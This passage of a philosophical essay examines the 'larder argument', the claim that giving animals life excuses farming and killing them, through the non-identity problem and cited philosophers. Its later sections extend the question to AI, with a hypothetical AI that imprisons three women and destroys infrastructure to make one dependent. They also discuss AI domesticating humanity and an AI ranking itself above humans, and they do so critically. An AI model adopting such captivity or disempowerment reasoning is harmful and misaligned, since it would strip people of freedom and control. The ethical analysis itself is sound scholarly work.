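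Woodward also argues that we shouldn't take on duties we know we will be unable to meet, and this seems more useful for farm animals. If a farmer owes his hens both enough food and reasonable health, he can't provide both to broiler breeding hens, which he underfeeds to control their weight, and he could have foreseen that before they hatched. The hens don't need to understand or claim their rights for this argument to apply. Harman thinks this explanation leaves out the most important thing, the harm itself. Her criticism is fair, because we would hardly care about the broken duty if the hens didn't suffer from hunger.

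Another possibility is that the wrong lies in people's attitudes. Thompson describes an objection to blind chickens based on the character of those who would breed them, who may seem willing to do anything to protect profits, rather than on harm to the birds. Palmer considers the idea that wanting a short-lived dog shows an unwillingness to accept the commitment of keeping a pet. But she notes that if breeding the dog harms nobody and adds happiness to the world, we need some other reason to call it arrogant. A bulldog can't feel insulted by the reasons it was bred, as a child might by her parents' reasons for having her, so the attitude would have to be wrong for a reason that doesn't depend on the animal's reaction.

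### Accepting the conclusion

Boonin's own solution is to accept that the girl does nothing wrong, as long as her child's life isn't worse than no life at all. David Heyd thinks we can't compare existence with non-existence, so conceiving a child doesn't wrong the child, even if the child's life will be miserable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boonin thinks our intuitions about these cases are unreliable because the cases are so unusual. In his view, an act that leaves someone badly off normally also makes them worse off than they would have been, and we find it hard to keep in mind that in these cases it doesn't. The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have kept the difference firmly in mind since Parfit pointed it out, and most still think the choices are wrong.

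Boonin's explanation is even less convincing for animals, because such cases are common. Palmer observes that people breed billions of animals a year, and a breeder who picks a sire and a dam is always choosing which animals will exist. Breeders compare possible litters as part of their job, so one who thinks it wrong to produce another wheezing bulldog probably has not forgotten that a healthier puppy would be a different dog.

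Accepting the conclusion requires no special capacities in animals and is the solution that best suits the larder argument, but it has the least attractive consequences. Palmer points out that people could then breed animals however they liked, provided the animals' lives were even marginally worth living. A poultry company could choose a lame strain over a sound one because it was slightly cheaper, and nobody could object on the chickens' behalf. Boonin's position would show at most that this choice was permissible, not that it did the lame birds a favour.

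### Burdens that someone could remove

The non-identity problem arises only for burdens that an animal could not have existed without. A bulldog's flat face is such a burden, but some of its effects are avoidable. A vet can widen her nostrils and remove excess tissue from her throat, and an owner can keep her cool in summer. If they could help her and don't, she is worse off than if they had. Palmer adds that breeders would be unlikely to want a treatment that removed the features they had bred for, even if one existed.

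On farms, this limit excludes most of what people object to. A pig could exist without a bare concrete floor or a rough journey to slaughter, and a caged hen would be the same hen in an aviary. A farmer may reply that he would not have bred the animal if he had to keep it better. But that depends on his plans and costs, whereas the bulldog's flat face is part of the body she was conceived with.

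## Whether giving life entitles the giver to set its terms

A farmer who crowds his pigs and slaughters them at six months can say that he would not have bred them on any other terms. He may conclude that the pigs' lives depended on those terms, so a pig can't enjoy its life and object to them. To test this claim, we can grant him the rest of the larder argument: demand for pork led to the pig's birth, its welfare total is +6, and its life is good for it.

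The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that an existing being has claims even against those who created it in order to violate those claims. The pig exists because of the farmer's plan, but the plan doesn't cancel any claims the pig has. Nozick's principle doesn't settle which claims a pig has, or what to do if respecting them would mean that nobody bred pigs.

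### Creating and treating

The usual reply to the farmer is that he first chooses to breed the pig and later makes a separate choice about how to house it and when to kill it. The first choice can be good for the pig and the second bad for it. Podgorski imagines a country where parents customarily bring up their first two children lovingly and then have more because they enjoy abusing them. The extra children live in squalor. Their parents beat them, and kill them once they are old enough to fight back. But the beatings are infrequent enough that the children are glad to be alive, and without the custom their parents would have stopped at two.

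Theodore, one of the younger children, meets every condition of the larder argument. He exists because of the custom, and his life is worth living. But no particular beating benefits him, and his existence doesn't depend on it, since he already exists. Podgorski grants that earlier cruelty to other children may have given Theodore's parents the idea of having him, but that doesn't make it acceptable for them to carry out the rest of the idea by beating him. Similarly, someone whose parents met as slaves would not have existed without slavery, but can object as strongly as anyone to being enslaved.

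Likewise, once the pig is born, the farmer can no longer treat non-existence as the baseline, because nothing he does now can make the pig never have existed. He can only choose between better and worse lives for it, such as +6 with slaughter at six months or +20 with good care into old age.

Loren Lomasky, who defends eating meat with a version of the larder argument, answers cases like Theodore's by appealing to rights that humans have and animals lack. Podgorski finds this position precarious because we need the larder argument only if animals matter enough that we need an excuse for how we treat them, but Lomasky also needs them to matter too little for the two-acts reply to protect them. If a large enough benefit can justify overriding a right, it isn't obvious that rights would protect Theodore either, since his benefit is having a life at all.

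McMahan objects to the killing without relying on animal rights. He doubts that animals have the rights of persons, because most of us would accept painlessly killing a chimpanzee whose organs could save two five-year-old children, but not killing another child to save them. He therefore compares the interests at stake when the farmer is about to kill the animal. If the animal provides one meal each for twenty people, they gain a few minutes of whatever extra pleasure they get from eating meat instead of plants. The animal loses years of meals and everything else it enjoys. McMahan thinks its loss is greater, even when heavily discounted because an animal's mind connects it only weakly to its own future.

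A pig provides far more than twenty meals, but correcting this doesn't reverse the result. If it provides 400, and each gives someone ten minutes of slightly greater pleasure, the total is about 67 hours. A pig that could have lived another nine and a half years, eating for an hour a day, loses almost 3,500 hours of pleasure from food alone. The farmer's income also counts on the human side, though he might be able to earn it another way.

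McMahan argues that a farmer can't offset the harm of killing an animal against the earlier benefit of giving it life, because parents could then justify killing their children on the same grounds.

In McMahan's view, anyone who creates a vulnerable, dependent animal for his own purposes arguably acquires duties to care for it, so he must either arrange that care or not create the animal. This is his reply to the objection that a farmer has no better option than killing his pig. The pig would probably starve or be killed by a car if released, and even committed animal-rights activists usually favour painlessly killing domesticated animals that nobody can house. If McMahan is right, someone who gives an animal life is more restricted in how he may treat it than a stranger is.

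### The package deal

A defender of farming can reply that the two choices are one. The farmer buys the sow, the barn and the feed because he expects to sell pork, and he wouldn't breed pigs if he knew he had to spare them. A rule against slaughter would therefore leave no pigs, rather than raise their lives from +6 to +20. Since no pig would be better off under such a rule, nobody could adopt it for the pigs' sake. The defender concludes that we should judge the life and its later use as a whole.

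This is a good argument about some policies. Suppose a government announces that farmers may not slaughter pigs from next year. Farmers stop breeding pigs and sell the last ones for meat, so when the law comes into force there are no pigs for it to protect. But if the ban were immediate and public money paid to feed the animals, the pigs already in the barns would live longer, which is an ordinary comparative benefit.

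The ban with a year's notice needs another justification, such as preventing farmers from wronging pigs. A law can have that purpose even if it makes nobody better off. A law against breeding people for slavery may also work by preventing their births, and hardly anyone would object to it for that reason.

Even if a policy that permits slaughter is good for the animals it creates, the farmer still has to justify killing each individual pig. McMahan compares the package deal to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country could deter a likely nuclear attack by building a device that would automatically annihilate the attacker. Building it might be permissible, and so might threatening retaliation that people would have to carry out themselves. But if the threat failed and the enemy attacked anyway, killing the enemy's population would serve no purpose and would be wrong, even if making the threat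 had been right. McMahan concludes that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it at the time, not on the value of the larger practice to which it belongs.

The defender can point out that slaughtering a pig, unlike nuclear retaliation, serves a purpose. It produces meat and pays for the next litter, and if every farmer spared their pigs at the last moment, there would soon be no more pigs. But slaughter benefits only later pigs, not the one the farmer is about to kill, so the defender is now relying on replaceability, a claim about how good the world is overall. McMahan adds that no animal has an interest in coming into existence, so the unborn pigs have no interests to weigh against the living pig's interest in staying alive.

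The package deal also excuses only the harsh treatment that breeding depends on. Suppose a farmer makes £12 profit on each pig, and that straw and extra space would cost him £5 per pig and raise the pig's welfare total from +6 to +9. He would still breed pigs if the law required these improvements, so he can't say that the pig had to be uncomfortable in order to exist. He could say this if the improvements cost £15, because he would then lose money on each pig.

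Under the package deal, a pig's claim to straw can depend on how much profit its owner wants. Suppose the farmer's neighbour has the same costs but refuses to farm for less than £10 profit per pig. The neighbour would stop breeding pigs if he had to provide straw, so the package deal allows him to do without it, while the first farmer has no such excuse. Since the two farmers' pigs are equally uncomfortable, it would be strange if the neighbour's had a weaker claim to straw because he wanted more money.

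A law has to cover both farmers. If it required straw, some pigs would live at +9 and others would never exist. On the total view, 100 pigs at +6 are worth 600, so the law would improve matters if at least 67 pigs remained. On a view that counts only the complaints of those who exist, the law is better for the pigs even if fewer than 67 remain, because it removes a complaint from those that live, and pigs that never exist can't complain.

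### When creating and treating are one act

McMahan's objection depends on there being a time when the farmer could spare the animal. He then imagines a case without such a time, in which we create animals with genes that make them die young, just when their meat tastes best. People would raise them in comfort and collect their bodies after they died. The animals would have lives worth living, and nobody would ever do anything to them that was against their interests. McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with this.

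On McMahan's reasoning, a pig that a farmer kills at six months loses something that a pig engineered to die at that age does not, even if both have a total of +6, because only the first could have lived longer. McMahan assumes the genetic change has no antidote. If the farmer had one and withheld it, he would again be choosing between a longer and a shorter life for an existing pig, and the two-acts reply would apply.

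McMahan is uneasy about this result because a similar practice with humans seems wrong. He imagines a crowded world where people may have extra children only to supply organs for transplants. In one version, doctors painlessly kill these extra people at fifty, which violates their right not to be killed. In another, a gene makes them die at fifty with healthy organs. This doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights, since it wouldn't be wrong to have a child with such a gene if any child one could have would inherit it.

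McMahan considers several other explanations of why the practice seems wrong. One is that we could create people with normal lifespans instead, but in his example that would add to the overcrowding without providing organs. Another is that it is unfair to create a group of people who will die earlier than everyone else. He doubts that an inequality that is worse for nobody is bad enough to explain the apparent wrong. A third is that we would be using these people for the sake of others, but we could take organs only from those who freely consented.

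McMahan doesn't settle on an explanation, and he accepts that the right one might count against engineered animals as well. He hesitates because most people would want to help parents avoid passing on such a gene if it appeared naturally in human beings, whereas we might welcome it in an animal raised for food. He isn't sure whether to trust this intuition. According to Heikkinen, McMahan later said in an interview that he still didn't know whether eating meat was wrong.

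A case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka raises a similar problem without any genetic engineering. In Kazez's (2010) retelling in *The Ethics of Procreation*, a couple who want $50,000 for a yacht agree to have a child who will be an evil man's slave. They know they can't back out once they sign the contract. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the boy has a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born.

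On the two-acts reply, the boy has a complaint against his master, who could free him, but not against his parents. Once they had signed the contract, they could only have him as a slave or not have him. If they had never signed it, they would probably have had a different child or none, since, as Kavka emphasises in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, even a slight difference in the circumstances of conception changes who will exist. Yet it is hard to believe that the couple did nothing wrong.

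One explanation is that we shouldn't create people merely as a means to our own ends, an idea Heikkinen traces to Kavka. Another is that parents owe their child care and protection, and this couple had sold their ability to provide them before he was born. The second explanation also applies to a hatchery that sells chicks to a grower it knows will treat them badly. But it doesn't count against creating McMahan's engineered animals, whose keepers look after them until they die. Someone who objects to creating those animals has to hold that pigs, too, shouldn't be used merely as a means, and many people accept that rule only for human beings.

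### The farmer and the diner

Podgorski argues that people who buy meat are in a different position from those who produce it. He accepts that buying meat causes farmers to raise more animals, and that people who pay someone else to commit a murder are not excused. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death is as bad for them as for us. His defence of buyers depends on which outcomes buyers and producers can each bring about.

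| Who is choosing | No pig | This pig at +6 | This pig at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, before breeding | possible | possible | possible |
| Farmer, after the pig's birth | impossible | possible | possible |
| Diner, buying pork | possible | possible | impossible |

In Podgorski's example, a pig named Dickey has a complaint against the farmer, who could have bred him and then kept him in a bigger pen and let him live. Dickey has no such complaint against the diner whose purchase led to his birth, because the diner could have prevented Dickey's suffering only by preventing his existence, which would not have been in Dickey's interest. Podgorski's principle is that causing someone to exist gives them no harm-based complaint if their life is good for them and no other act would have given them a better one.

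Podgorski thinks this is plausible for human beings too. In his example, you are about to buy some chocolate when an infallible oracle tells you that the purchase will lead, through a complicated chain of events, to Theodore's birth. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to be alive. If you don't buy the chocolate, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks it is permissible to buy it. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase would lead to extra abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong.

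The diner's defence covers only animals with lives worth living. Podgorski thinks this excludes caged hens and many other animals on factory farms. Like Norwood, he thinks beef cattle are the most likely to qualify. The defence also doesn't apply if buying meat makes life worse for animals that will exist anyway, as it might with hunting. Podgorski thinks this rarely happens on farms, because most animals there live on a fixed schedule and die before a change in demand could affect them.

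Even then, the defence works only against objections based on harm. Podgorski accepts that eating meat could still be wrong because it damages the environment or makes the diner complicit in the farmer's wrongdoing. He thinks reasons like complicity are generally weaker than reasons based on harm. Enjoying videos of cruel pranks may be wrong, for example, but it isn't as bad as playing the pranks. He also worries that his argument could make people complacent about factory farming, whose treatment of animals he regards as one of the great wrongs of history.

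Kavka's couple are a problem for this claim about weaker reasons. Like the diner, they can cause someone to exist with a life worth living but can't give him a better one, so on Podgorski's principle their son has no harm-based complaint against them. Podgorski can still say that they acted wrongly for some other reason, but selling a child into slavery is a serious wrong, so that reason would have to be strong. Podgorski would then need to show that it carries less weight against someone who pays for meat.

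Heikkinen makes a similar objection by imagining a farm for human organs. The children raised there suffer from painful diseases, live in something like a kindergarten, and die of natural causes at seven. Doctors then use their kidneys to save other people. The children's lives are worth living and their carers treat them as well as possible, so the view behind the diner's defence implies that nobody has wronged them. Heikkinen thinks patients who needed kidneys could even complain if we refused to build such farms.

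Podgorski could say that the organ farm is wrong because it uses children as means, while buying the chocolate is permissible because Theodore's birth is a side effect of the purchase. Heikkinen replies that using others as means would then be a very serious wrong, and equally serious when done to animals if they have the same moral status as human beings. He is more inclined to doubt that buying the chocolate is permissible. We may excuse it because holding someone responsible for the distant results of buying a snack seems too demanding.

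Heikkinen uses the example of an automated chicken farm to test whether the diner's defence depends on having a farmer to blame. A customer clicks a button, and a machine prints a fertilised egg. The chicken grows so fast that it develops health problems, though its life is just worth living, and after a few weeks its heart stops. No one could have given that chicken a better life. The defence implies that nothing is wrong with this, but Heikkinen expects it to trouble most readers. He accepts that some may not be troubled. Someone who approves of McMahan's engineered animals might object only to the health problems and prefer to create healthier chickens.

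Heikkinen also argues that some purchases affect animals that already exist. A dairy cow first gives birth at about two and usually produces milk until she is between four and six. This gives a farmer time to respond to demand by making her pregnant again, and her existence didn't depend on those later pregnancies. Sows also live long enough for demand to lead to extra litters. On this reasoning, a vegetarian who gives up meat but eats cheese may have chosen the worse product to keep.

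This result depends on what farmers do when demand falls. A cow that doesn't get pregnant again stops producing milk, so the farmer may send her to slaughter instead of resting her. Heikkinen answers that it would be odd to have a duty to save cows by buying milk but no duty to save them in other ways, such as blocking the lorries that take them to slaughter. He thinks the diner's defence could allow someone to eat a sausage roll for breakfast and later that day oblige them to vote for a ban on slaughter. This is surprising but consistent, because the vote could protect pigs that are already alive.

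He also objects that the diner's defence gives the wrong answer to the non-identity problem. It would excuse burning cheap fuel that leaves later generations with worse lives, because those people would not otherwise have existed. Podgorski is willing to accept this kind of conclusion. He adds that a diner who orders one steak can still order another from an animal that was treated better, so ordering meat is unlike conceiving one child instead of another. Heikkinen replies that money spent on the first steak can't be spent on the second, or on a sanctuary, so the diner is still choosing which animals will exist.

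### The claim that we have a duty to eat meat

Podgorski tries to show only that eating some meat is permissible, whereas Nick Zangwill argues that eating animals is "our duty" when it is "part of a practice that has benefited animals" (quoted in a published reply, *Whatever It Is We Owe to Animals, It's Not to Eat*). He compares our relationship with farm animals to friendship, because each side has long depended on the other. He thinks we owe it to sheep and cattle to continue a tradition that has been good for them and for us. This duty doesn't require us to create as much animal happiness as possible.

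A reply on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog questions how much moral weight Zangwill can give to animals that don't yet exist. Zangwill would answer that the duty he argues for rests on what the practice has already done for actual animals. But a past benefit to sheep doesn't obviously give the people who provided it a duty to the sheep. When parents care for a child, it is the child who may later owe them something. Sheep have also given us wool, milk and meat, so we may owe them something, but it is hard to see how killing them would repay them.

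Zangwill answers McMahan's claim that the gift of life is irrelevant at slaughter. He imagines a farm animal that can reason and speak for an hour and uses the time to ask people to spare it. Zangwill calls this animal a selfish free rider because it owes its life to a practice that depends on slaughter, yet wants an exemption that would end the practice if every animal received one. He thinks the animal is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each individual gains by not cooperating but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates.

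But if everyone spared the animals now alive, each of those animals would do better. The only ones that would miss out are animals that would then never exist. Zangwill's point makes more sense across generations, where the slaughter of earlier animals made a living animal's birth possible. Even so, as Salt observed, no animal agreed to the bargain. We don't usually expect someone to give up their life in return for a benefit they had no chance to refuse, and sparing one sheep wouldn't end the practice.

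Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, argues that Zangwill ignores ways of benefiting animals without slaughtering them. Zangwill guesses that at least 5% of meat comes from animals with good lives. Kappes applies this to the roughly 40 billion mammals and birds on farms at any one time, which gives about 2 billion animals. We could replace them if we kept a quarter more laying hens in good conditions, or if one person in four had an extra pet. The hens are the weaker suggestion, because about half of all chicks are male, and somebody would also have to feed the cockerels and the old hens. But Kappes doesn't need both suggestions to work. If people can maintain a mutually beneficial relationship with animals by keeping pets, the history of that relationship doesn't give them a duty to eat meat.

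Kappes also questions how Zangwill decides what counts as a practice. The practice of raising sheep kindly and eating them may have a good history, but the broader practice of raising animals for meat includes factory farming, which Zangwill accepts his argument doesn't support. He would have to explain why we inherit a duty to continue the narrower practice rather than a duty to end the broader one. In Kappes's example, even if we had a duty to continue the beneficial practice of having children, we wouldn't have a separate duty to continue having them on the Sabbath.

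Zangwill denies that his argument would justify raising human beings for food. He says that people have special rights because they can reflect on their own minds and change them, and that no group of people depends on cannibals for its existence. The second point is true but doesn't help with Kavka's case, in which the boy owes his existence to the contract that made him a slave. Zangwill therefore has to rely on the boy's rights to condemn his enslavement.

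## Whether a maker or keeper of persons could use the same defence

Salt insisted that if the larder argument excuses farmers, it must also excuse people who breed human beings. The English philosopher John Locke had answered a human version of the argument two centuries earlier, in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). He was replying to Sir Robert Filmer, who claimed that begetting children gives a father absolute power over them, and that kings hold the same power. In the chapter on fatherhood, which Anthony Comegna has reprinted, Locke complains that Filmer never says why begetting gives this power, so he answers a reason he had heard from others, that a father has power over his child's life because he gave the child life.

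Locke first replies that giving someone a thing doesn't always entitle the giver to take it back. He then argues that God, not parents, gives life. A father can't explain how his child's eye works or mend it when it fails, and at conception he was probably thinking only of his own pleasure. But Locke makes the risky concession that anyone who really could build a living creature and put a soul into it "might indeed have some pretence [claim] to destroy his own workmanship".

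Some of Filmer's allies pointed out that parents had often sold or abandoned their children. Locke replied that if custom proves a right, it also proves a right to eat one's children. He cited a report, like the one Salt later cited, of people in Peru who ate the children they fathered with captive women. According to Locke's source, Garcilaso de la Vega, a historian of the Incas, they killed the children at about thirteen and ate the mothers too once they could have no more. Whether or not the story is true, it fits the larder argument closely, because these fathers had children "on purpose to fatten and eat them".

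Nozick objected that, by Locke's second reply, a man who plants and waters a seed doesn't own the tree, because he doesn't fully understand how to make one. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, answers that Locke was distinguishing creators from producers. A creator decides what a thing's nature and purpose are, and only God does that. Farmers and parents merely produce, within limits God has set. Locke would therefore let a rancher eat his steer because those limits allow people to use animals, though not one another, and not because the rancher had bred it.

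### Existential debt

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an artificial intelligence with humanlike reason and feelings would deserve the moral consideration we give human beings. One objection they consider is that such an AI would owe us its existence, so we could end or exploit its life as we pleased, provided the life had been worthwhile overall. They call this the objection from existential debt.

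Suppose you build a robot of this kind for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, you decide you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as you do. You call it an ingrate, tell it to be thankful for the time it has had, and say that the money is yours to spend.

The robot has cost you $1,240 over two years. If this were an ordinary debt, a machine with human abilities could probably earn enough to repay it fairly quickly. But you assume in your reply that the robot owes a debt it can never pay off, however much it earns.

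Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot to a steer that grazes happily and exists only because a rancher planned to kill it for meat. Taken together, the breeding and killing may look acceptable. They also imagine a religious woman who is dying young of cancer and doesn't believe in an afterlife. She might console herself that her life has been good, so God has given her nothing to resent. But she chooses to see her own life this way, whereas the robot is told to by its owner.

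They think the robot's case is closer to that of a boy who lives happily for his first eight years. On his ninth birthday, his parents, Ana and Vijay, decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They say that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, and that he had eight happy years and has nothing to resent.

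Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this defence for the boy and for any AI with humanlike capacities. They say the boy may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but this doesn't entitle them to end his life. They aren't sure how well the argument works for animals raised for food, such as the steer.

The example shows that giving someone a good life doesn't in general permit killing them, even if the giver would not have given it on any other terms. Anyone who excuses the rancher has to find a relevant difference between the steer and the boy. A debt for being given life can't be that difference, because the boy would owe his parents as much as the steer owes the rancher.

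### Why making someone adds duties

Schwitzgebel and Garza then reverse the objection, arguing that by deliberately creating an AI like us, we would become responsible for its welfare. We would have to support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and avoid giving it features that doomed it to pointless misery. Someone who bought such an AI and switched it on, or adopted it from a previous owner, would take on similar responsibilities.

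Schwitzgebel and Garza consider three relationships as models for a maker's duties to an AI. An employer's duties are usually too weak, though they might suit an AI that could live independently and willingly took the job. A parent's duties fit better when the AI depends on its maker and the maker shapes its character. The closest model for someone running a simulated world with conscious inhabitants may be a god, since that person could send disasters, raise the dead and adjust the inhabitants' minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that gods have obligations to their creatures, which some religious traditions deny.

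This reversal is persuasive because parents' duties seem to come from what parents have done. They chose to have a child who would need them, so they can't treat the child's need as they would a stranger's. But the same is true of the rancher, who chose the steer's breed, its pasture and its existence. McMahan made a similar claim about farmers. Schwitzgebel and Garza can say that a maker owes less to a steer than to a child, since a steer needs less and may have a lower moral status. It is harder to see how making a steer could *reduce* what its maker owes it, as the larder argument requires.

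### Three prisoners

Now suppose that the AI is the maker or keeper of human beings. It keeps three women in small cells, with enough food but little company and nothing to do, and tells each that she owes it her life. It created Eve from artificial cells, rescued Ruth from a plague that would have killed her, and captured Clara after destroying the farms and power stations that had kept her alive.

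Suppose each woman's life so far has a welfare total of +30. If the AI stops supporting her, she will die with that total. Staying in the cell until old age would raise it to +40, and decent care, with company, space and something worthwhile to do, would raise it to +80.

| Prisoner | If the AI had never acted | If it stops supporting her now | Cell until old age | Decent care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
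| Eve, created | no Eve | +30 | +40 | +80 |
| Ruth, rescued | +30 | +30 | +40 | +80 |
| Clara, captured | +100 | +30 | +40 | +80 |

For each of the three women, the AI can now let her die, keep her in the cell or treat her decently. Only the baseline in the first column differs, and the AI's defence depends on it.

Only Eve's case raises the puzzle about non-existence. But as with the pig, the choice to create her doesn't justify giving her +40 now when she could have +80. Nozick's principle that a being has claims even against its maker applies directly to her, and so does Kavka's example of the slave child.

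Locke's second reply would not protect Eve, because this AI could list, explain and repair the parts of her body. Franklin-Hall asks whether someone who used bioengineering or AI to design a rational being would have a creator's rights. He suggests Locke might answer that we are God's workmanship, so anything we make is God's creation too. But he admits that this answer would make Locke's argument about parents' ignorance unnecessary. Locke's first reply is better, because it applies however skilled the maker is.

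Ruth existed before the AI helped her, so her rescue is an ordinary comparative benefit. The cell gives her +40 instead of +30, and the AI can truthfully say that she is better off because of its help. No farmer can straightforwardly say that about breeding a pig. But like the vet who treats the pig's foot, the AI doesn't gain a right to use her as it pleases.

The rescue can justify any hardship it requires. If the plague is still spreading and the only safe shelter is a small cell, +40 may be the best the AI can offer, and Ruth has no complaint about the cell. If the AI could easily provide decent care, the plague doesn't justify withholding the other 40 units. The German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf thought that parents' authority had a similar limit. As Franklin-Hall explains, he held that parents need power over their children's actions to care for them properly, and must use it for the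 children's good. This power shrinks as the children grow up. By the same reasoning, the AI may stop Ruth from opening the door during the plague but not after it.

The AI might reply that it had no duty to rescue her, so it can't be wrong to rescue her on harsh terms that leave her better off. But if rescuing her was easy, it probably did have a duty. And an optional rescue doesn't entitle the rescuer to do what he likes afterwards. A passer-by who carries a child out of a burning house may not lock her in his cellar, even if he had no duty to go in.

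Ruth, unlike Eve or a pig, could also have been asked whether she would accept the cell. If she had agreed, that would be evidence that she preferred it to dying, but not that the terms were fair.

The AI can make the same comparison for Clara, whose life totals +40 in the cell and would total +30 without its support. But she would starve without that support only because the AI destroyed what she lived on. If it had left her alone, her life would have totalled +100, so its conduct as a whole has left her 60 worse off. A captor can't claim to do someone a favour by relieving a danger it caused.

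The AI should still feed Clara, because the alternative is worse for her. But even decent care would leave her 20 short of the life she would have had, so it also owes her whatever it can do to restore her independence. It can't claim authority over her in return for not killing her, because it already owed her that. Thomas Hobbes's account of parental dominion implies that it could. According to Franklin-Hall, he based that dominion on the child's submission to a stronger power that might otherwise destroy it, as a conqueror might.

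Clara's baseline is less clear if a disaster was coming anyway. Suppose the plague would have killed her a year later, at +35. The AI's shelter then leaves her 5 better off overall, and the AI can take credit for saving her from the plague, but not from the hunger the AI itself caused.

People can also lose their independence without being attacked. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* suggests that beneficial collaboration with AI is far more likely to turn into dependency and domestication than to end in annihilation. If people freely handed over their farms and power stations, the AI would not have robbed them as it robbed Clara. But if it encouraged them to give up the means of living without it so that they couldn't leave, it would be responsible for much of their dependence.

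Clara may also have a daughter in captivity who would not have existed if Clara had stayed free. The AI could then use the same defence with the daughter as with Eve. But it can still release the daughter or treat her better, and it would be strange if it could excuse the capture by waiting a generation.

A common comparison between people and dogs raises the same problem. In his Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) contrasts his two well-fed dogs with their wolf ancestors and considers AI domesticating humans in a similar way. A captured wolf could be better or worse off than it would have been in the wild, but a modern dog could never have been a wolf. Likewise, if an AI domesticated us, we could compare our lives with the free lives we had lost, but our distant descendants would have no lost lives of their own to compare.

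A keeper's best defence may be that confinement protects others, rather than that the keeper gave or saved a life. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, considers whether people may test a powerful AI by confining it in an artificial world. He thinks that if the AI is a person, this would normally be imprisoning an innocent, and that having made it gives us something like a parent's responsibilities. But he accepts that protecting others can sometimes justify confinement, as in a quarantine. The risk would have to be very large, and a government agency would have to do the confining, supervised by an unbiased court that recognised the AI's possible rights. An AI that confined dangerous people could give the same reason, but it would have to show that they were dangerous, and having made them wouldn't support its case.

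### What people have that steers lack

One way to condemn the AI but excuse the rancher is to say that people can refuse consent, make plans and feel resentment.

One difference is that a person can refuse consent. If Ruth refuses to stay in the cell and the AI locks her in, it overrides her decision as well as making her life worse. A steer can pull away from the slaughterhouse ramp, but it can't consider an offer and reject it. However, being unable to refuse isn't the same as agreeing. A baby can't refuse either, and that doesn't give its parents the right to kill it.

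Captivity and death are also worse for a person because they disrupt her plans. Clara may have been bringing up a child or building a house, whereas a steer presumably has no such plans. This could make killing a steer easier to justify than killing a person. But the rancher would then be excused because the steer loses little, not because he bred it.

If moral protection depends on these capacities, we also need to explain why it covers children. Franklin-Hall says Locke counted children as our equals because they can become rational, which Locke took as evidence of what God intends for them. It is less clear why potential should matter so much without that belief. Potential also can't explain why we should protect people who will never be able to reason, so a defender who wants to protect them needs another basis.

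Resentment is the least reliable of the three, because a maker might be able to prevent it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry that people will want to create "cheerfully suicidal" AI servants, whose cheerfulness would make it easy to believe that nothing was wrong. They recommend giving any AI with full moral status self-respect and the freedom to explore values its makers didn't choose. An AI could likewise design Eve to love her cell. Her enjoyment would be real and would raise her welfare total. But her lack of complaint would be weak evidence that the AI had treated her fairly, because it had designed her not to complain.

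Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose a precautionary rule for creating AI: avoid acts that any reasonable and widely supported moral theory condemns as heinous. Some versions of utilitarianism might allow people to create rational beings and then enslave and kill them, as long as total happiness increased. Rights-based theories forbid this, so the rule does too. They acknowledge that the rule can give too much weight to a false theory, but they think caution is especially suitable here because nothing terrible is likely to happen if we don't create such beings. An AI deciding whether to create Eve could usually reason the same way, since nobody is worse off if she never exists.

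### Whether an AI could draw the line above us

If people may eat steers because steers reason far worse than we do, a far more capable AI could use the same argument against us. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that whatever we value morally, apart from being human, some possible AI could have more of it. They adapt Nozick's example of a utility monster, a being that gets 100 units of pleasure from each cookie, while a person gets one unit. Under simple utilitarianism, the monster should get all the cookies. An AI like this could defend imprisoning people by citing how much it enjoyed the results, without claiming that they owed it anything.

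One response treats rationality as a threshold, so that every being above it has the same status and rights, however intelligent it is. Locke held a view of this kind. He admitted that the gap in understanding between some people is wider than the gap between some people and some animals, but he denied that this entitles the wise to rule the simple. According to Franklin-Hall, Locke thought that anyone who could understand that a moral law binds them met the threshold. He said that a monkey able to reason in this way would count as a man in the moral sense.

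We have put this threshold just below ourselves, which is suspicious, and an AI could put its own just above us. To answer the AI, we need a reason for our threshold that doesn't depend on who is cleverest. One possible reason is that Eve understands that someone is holding her captive, can ask why, and can judge whether the answer is good. The AI's better reasoning doesn't make her cell less lonely, and it doesn't reduce the AI's obligation to answer her, because she can still understand, ask and judge.

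This is a good defence of Eve, but it makes the rancher harder to defend. A steer's capacity to feel pain and enjoy grazing doesn't shrink because people are more intelligent. The rancher can still argue that steers lack some ability that makes killing a person especially wrong, and that wouldn't justify an AI in killing people who have that ability. But if he says only that steers are far beneath us, the AI can use the same argument against him. Perhaps it has some morally important capacity that we can't imagine, as steers can't imagine making a promise. It would still have to explain why our lacking that capacity made it acceptable to keep us in cells.

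### What an AI might actually do

None of this predicts how an AI would behave. An AI could hold people captive without trying to justify it, and if it did offer a justification, refuting it wouldn't make the AI let them go.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether an AI that valued something humans provide, such as symmetry or truth, would keep us alive and well. They think it would usually find a more efficient source and have no use for us. If it somehow did need humans, they say, it would probably keep us in farms, because using fewer resources on each person would let it keep more of us. It might also clone or redesign people to suit its purpose.

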